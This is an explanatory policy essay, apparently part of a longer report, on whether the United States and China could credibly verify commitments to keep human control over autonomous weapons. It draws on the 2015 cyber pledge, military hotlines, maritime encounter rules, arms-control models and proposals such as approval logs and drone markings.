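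But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, and Beijing may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment. Most of the decline needs another explanation, and FireEye suggested several. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain. In 2013, FireEye had publicly traced years of theft to a Chinese army unit. In May 2014, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage, and the timing of those charges best fits the start of the decline. In the weeks before the visit, the press also reported that Obama was considering sanctions, and the Council on Foreign Relations thought this threat had worked.

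The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found, mostly on its clients' networks, and a critic quoted by The Christian Science Monitor thought the sample too small to show a rise or a decline. However, MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that intelligence officials, who had other sources, quietly agreed with FireEye. It seems most likely that intrusions did fall, that the decline began under American pressure, and that the pledge then helped to prolong it.

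After the pledge, FireEye still saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. One of them returned to an American software company in early 2016 and looked at files on navigation projects. The pledge prohibited only theft intended to give companies a competitive advantage, and outsiders cannot observe intent. FireEye noted that navigation technology has military as well as commercial uses, so a government caught with such files could say it wanted them for its navy.

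The Trump administration and China reaffirmed the pledge in October 2017, but it broke down the following year. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's bounds. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers with working for China's Ministry of State Security to hack companies that manage other firms' networks. American officials called this a violation of the pledge, and China denied it. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China may have seen less reason to avoid sanctions over hacking when Washington was already imposing tariffs for other reasons.

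A promise to keep weapons under human control would be harder to monitor than the cyber pledge. Hacked companies had evidence on their own computers, and private investigators could count the break-ins without China's permission. If a Chinese drone attacked a target in an exercise without human approval, only China would have a record of it.

### Calls that China did not answer

Washington and Beijing set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008. On the military link, one side requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, although officials may talk immediately if both sides want to, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). A former Pentagon official who negotiated the arrangement recalled that the Chinese staff answered test calls and accepted holiday greetings, but that when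 Americans raised anything sensitive, the staff promised to check with their leaders and nothing happened.

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) describes most of the cases below. The 2009 case comes from Fortune. Some of these calls went through embassies or other channels rather than the hotlines.

| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Jiang Zemin refused Bill Clinton's call for several days |
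| An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided, 2001 | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship, 2009 | The phone rang unanswered; officials talked about 24 hours later |
| China feared an American attack before the US election, 2020 | The top US general got through and reassured his counterpart |
| House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, 2022 | Two senior American defense leaders could not reach their counterparts |
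| An American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, 2023 | The defense minister refused the US defense secretary's call |

During the 2001 crisis, President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. After the balloon incident, China's defense ministry said it had refused the call because the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

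Freeman and McFarland think better equipment would not fix Beijing's distrust of these channels. Chinese leaders believe that American ships and aircraft cause most of the crises by operating near China, and that a reliable hotline would make it safer for them to continue. Chinese strategists also see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick call could waste. Few Chinese officials have the authority to improvise, and an officer who spoke freely to a foreign general could face accusations of foreign influence, so nobody talks until the top leadership has decided what to say.

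Some Chinese scholars add that the Soviet example does not fit a weaker power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union could be open with each other because their forces were balanced. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University says China puts its ability to retaliate, and the secrecy that protects it, ahead of reassurance.

The 2020 call suggests that a channel for AI incidents might work when the side receiving a message wants to know the other's intentions. China thought it might soon be attacked and wanted to know what the Americans intended. If an American drone malfunctioned near the Chinese coast, Beijing would have a similar reason to accept a message that this was not an attack. If a Chinese drone malfunctioned, a Chinese officer would need permission to admit it, which could take days. The risk expert Christian Ruhl proposes a text-based line through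 which a junior official could acknowledge a message without formally replying. This would fit the Chinese system better than a phone call, and the sender would at least know that someone had received the warning.

### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

In 1994 an American aircraft carrier and a Chinese nuclear submarine confronted each other for three days in the Yellow Sea. The Los Angeles Times article *Encounters Routine for U.S. Patrol Missions* traces the two countries' 1998 maritime safety agreement to that episode. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998), between the U.S. Department of Defense and China's Ministry of National Defense, provided for annual meetings with an agenda that both sides had to approve, but it set no rules of conduct. Disputes over the agreement were to be settled by consultation, and either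 side could withdraw with three months' notice.

The 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement did not prevent the 2001 collision between a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter, in which the Chinese pilot died. More detailed rules might not have helped much. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) found that international rules already covered such encounters and that China sometimes chose not to follow them. Beijing regards American military surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast as illegal and hostile, and uses risky maneuvers to discourage it.

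The United States and the Soviet Union had more success with their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Redden and Saunders attribute this to both sides' fear of escalation, the similar surveillance both had begun to conduct, and their improving relations. In 2012 they found these conditions too weak between the United States and China. The two countries' interests are now more alike on autonomous weapons, because both are building large numbers of drones and either could lose a ship to the other's software error.

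China had long opposed an American-style agreement on military encounters because it implied an adversarial relationship like that of the Cold War, according to a news report republished by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. It changed its position in 2014, and the two militaries signed one memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities and another on conduct when their ships and aircraft meet. The Diplomat's *US and China Conclude Annual Military Safety Talks in Hawaii* (2017) credits the long series of meetings under the 1998 agreement with producing the new rules. Zhou Bo of China's Academy of Military Science welcomed the conduct rules partly because they treated the two militaries as equals (*A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, 2015). In 2015 the governments added sections on air encounters and crisis communications. Washington also wanted a standing arrangement for missile-launch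 notices, but still did not have one a decade later.

In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China had suspended the annual safety meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. American officials reported fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, and the meetings resumed in April 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024). The rules were the same throughout, so the political relationship probably mattered more than their wording. But American pilots could film violations, and the Pentagon could publish the videos to embarrass Beijing.

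### Why human control is hard to inspect

A camera cannot show whether a person approved an attack, and a Patriot battery looks the same in automatic and semi-automatic mode. Two drones may have identical hardware and differ only in a software setting that determines whether they wait for permission to fire. Inspecting that setting would reveal little about how the drone would operate later, because its owner could change the setting in minutes.

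Nuclear arms control usually depends on inspecting physical objects. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors used radiation detectors to distinguish types of missile by the neutrons their warheads emitted. New START inspectors could count the warheads on a missile. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no equivalent of these measurements. Researchers are studying how neural networks reach their results, but their methods cannot yet provide evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that inspectors at a data center would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computing.

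Inspectors could compare a drone's software with an approved copy. A common method is to compute a short code, called a hash, from the whole program. Any change to the program changes the hash, so a match would show that the drone was carrying the approved version at that moment, but not which version it would carry in a war. The approved version could also be misused. If a drone waits for an approval message by radio, another program could send that message automatically, and the drone could not distinguish it from one sent by an officer who had considered the decision.

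### When inspection reveals too much

Very intrusive inspections could solve some of these problems, but rivals seldom accept them. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why, using a model in which one state may secretly arm and another wants to prevent this. In the model, monitoring must detect cheating often enough to deter the first state, but it must not reveal so much that the second would do better to exploit the information by attacking or by building up its own forces.

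If τ is the chance that monitoring detects cheating, the first condition sets a minimum and the second a maximum. A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if

minimum τ needed for deterrence ≤ maximum τ that is safe.

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access that exposes cheating often also exposes military weaknesses. They show that without this security problem, the two states could always agree on some level of monitoring, and it would never have to be perfect.

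Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. It feared that Washington would use them to help overthrow it. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the 2003 invasion. Coe and Vaynman also examine the years between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. Their three cases include arms races that account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, though the trade-off was not the only obstacle to arms control in these cases.

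A pledge of human control meets neither condition well. In the model, a state needs closer monitoring if it can cheat quickly and if the forbidden activity resembles a permitted one. Removing an approval step is quick, and the weapon looks the same afterward. Inspection is also especially dangerous when it could expose other secrets. The software that contains a drone's approval step may also contain its methods for recognizing ships and resisting jamming, which an enemy could study and learn to defeat. Inspecting nuclear warning software would be even more dangerous, because it would reveal which attacks the system might miss.

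*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with a built-in processor that could prove certain facts about how the chip behaves. Such chips might ease the trade-off by letting states show that their drones require human approval without revealing the rest of the software.

Aarne and Petrie call the military use of this idea "still quite speculative". A chip that only reported on its behavior would offer no protection once its owner stopped the reports, though the other side could respond in kind. A chip that enforced a rule would offer stronger protection, but its owner might replace it when war began. Someone would also have to turn "human control" into a rule that a machine could check.

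Both countries would have to trust the factory too. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one chip in every 1,000. If a government had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance that testers would pick at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

With 100 altered chips, enough for a small swarm, the chance falls to about 10%.

### A two-state example

Reliable inspection matters more in some situations than in others. Suppose two states each choose whether to keep human review of their weapons' attacks or automate those attacks. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the state making the choice.

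| | The other state reviews | The other state automates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human review | 4 | 0 |
| Automate | 3 | 1 |

The best outcome for both is that both keep review, because neither then risks a war that a software error starts. The worst is to review alone and react too slowly. If p is the chance that the other state will keep review, reviewing is worth 4p on average. Automating is worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p. Reviewing is therefore better if

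4p > 1 + 2p, which means p > 0.5.

Each state does better by reviewing if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to review. At 60%, reviewing has an expected value of 2.4 and automating 2.2. At 40%, the values are 1.6 and 1.8, so a state that would prefer mutual review will automate out of fear. A modest amount of reassurance, or a false rumor that the other side has already automated, can change the decision.

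Now suppose that automating alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because it would win a war over Taiwan. Automating is then worth 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p, which is always more than the 4p from restraint, so even a state that fully trusted its rival would automate. Both states would end up with 1, although each would get 4 if both held back. Reassurance cannot solve this, because each state gains by breaking its promise if the other keeps it.

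Monitoring could still help. Suppose the other state has a chance d of discovering the cheating early enough to automate as well, which reduces the cheat's payoff from 5 to 1. Cheating against a state that reviews is then worth 5 − 4d, which is less than 4 if d is above 25%. Monitoring would therefore need to catch only a little more than one cheat in four, which is consistent with Coe and Vaynman's finding that it need not be perfect. But discovering the other side's software a week after an hour-long battle would be too late to deter cheating.

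The nuclear decision probably resembles the version with 3, because letting a machine order a launch offers little advantage and could start a war by accident. Drones that must fight through heavy jamming may be closer to the version with 5. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warns that confidence-building on AI must overcome the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe (Xiao, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*). Reassurance could be enough to overcome it in the first version, but in the second the states would also need a way to detect cheating.

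### Definitions, doctrine and tests

Most proposals for the US–China talks avoid inspections. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the new AI dialogue and incident channel include no verification or enforcement, and judges them as confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. According to Lawfare, governments have turned to such measures because treaties have become harder to conclude, and American officials can adopt them without Congress. One way to judge such a measure is to ask whether it would give one state good reason to think the other keeps human review, or make it more likely to notice if the other stopped.

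A shared definition of human control would show whether the two governments are promising the same thing. They could start with the Geneva description and their experts' glossary. A government could still evade the definition by adding a "confirm" button that nobody has time to use and declaring the weapon under human control. This would be harder if the definition referred to things others might observe, such as whether a weapon can attack after losing contact with its operator. The 2015 cyber pledge shows that a definition based on intent is hard to check.

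If the two sides exchanged doctrine, each would learn who in the other's forces must approve an autonomous weapon or an attack. The United States already publishes Directive 3000.09, so China would have to reveal more. Even a short Chinese document would be informative, because armies train soldiers to follow written rules and American intelligence could compare the document with Chinese exercises. If drones kept attacking after the exercise organizers jammed their radio links, analysts would have reason to doubt that China followed a rule requiring approval of each attack. Either government could still keep its real rules in a secret annex or allow exceptions in wartime, and the American directive openly provides for waivers.

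The two countries could also agree on how to test weapons and their operators. They might require a drone to return or stop when it loses contact, or test whether reviewers notice planted false targets. Each could invite the other to watch a demonstration, which would show that the system can work with human review, but not whether the demonstration model matched the weapons in service or whether engineers had changed the software since. The hosts would also worry about revealing how their drones respond to jamming. They could more safely share the test procedures without the results, but this would show only that both sides know how to run a good test.

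### Logs, markings and incident reports

Logs of human approval would provide more direct evidence. A weapon or command system could record who approved each attack, when, and what information they had. If an officer approved 1,000 targets in 20 minutes, or one every 1.2 seconds, an investigator would know that the review was a formality. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would require American autonomous weapons to record how they selected targets, so some of the necessary equipment may exist anyway.

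Neither country would give its rival a full record of its targets. Each could instead hand over a hash of each day's log, without revealing the contents, and release the log only if an incident led to a dispute. The hash would prove that nobody had rewritten the log afterward, but not that the entries were true when the system made them. A government could have software enter approvals under an officer's name, or keep a second set of weapons that record nothing. Logs are therefore more useful for explaining one accident than for proving that a whole army keeps its promise.

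Marking autonomous systems would help officers who encounter them interpret their behavior. Ships already use agreed signals of this kind. For example, a ship that has lost its normal ability to maneuver shows two red lights at night. An uncrewed boat could use a light or radio signal to show that software is steering it. An American captain might then interpret a sudden turn as a machine's error rather than a threat. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior (Supplement)* (2015), the two sides can add annexes to the 2014 conduct rules by mutual consent, so they could introduce markings without negotiating a new agreement.

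A marking could show that a vehicle has no crew, but it could hardly show whether a person must approve its attacks, because the same vehicle can switch between modes that require approval and modes that don't. Its owner could also turn the signal off, or use it on a remotely controlled boat to make a deliberate provocation look like a malfunction. In wartime, both sides would remove markings that helped the enemy find their drones. Markings would be most useful in peacetime encounters around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which could turn into a crisis by accident.

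Most of these measures aim to make a crisis less likely. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* distinguishes such measures from ones that limit the damage once a crisis has begun, and incident notification belongs mainly to the second group. A report that a drone had lost contact and was heading toward the other side's ships would give their crews a chance to avoid or disable it. It would also show that the sender was willing to admit a failure. A government could evade the obligation by staying silent, reporting only trivial incidents or calling a deliberate attack an accident.

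The receiving side can check some of these reports against its own radar and satellite data. If China reported a runaway drone that American sensors had already tracked, and the times and positions matched, Washington would have some reason to believe the next report. Small incidents in quiet periods could build up a record of accurate reports, but only if Chinese officers are allowed to send the first message before their leaders have agreed on a full explanation.
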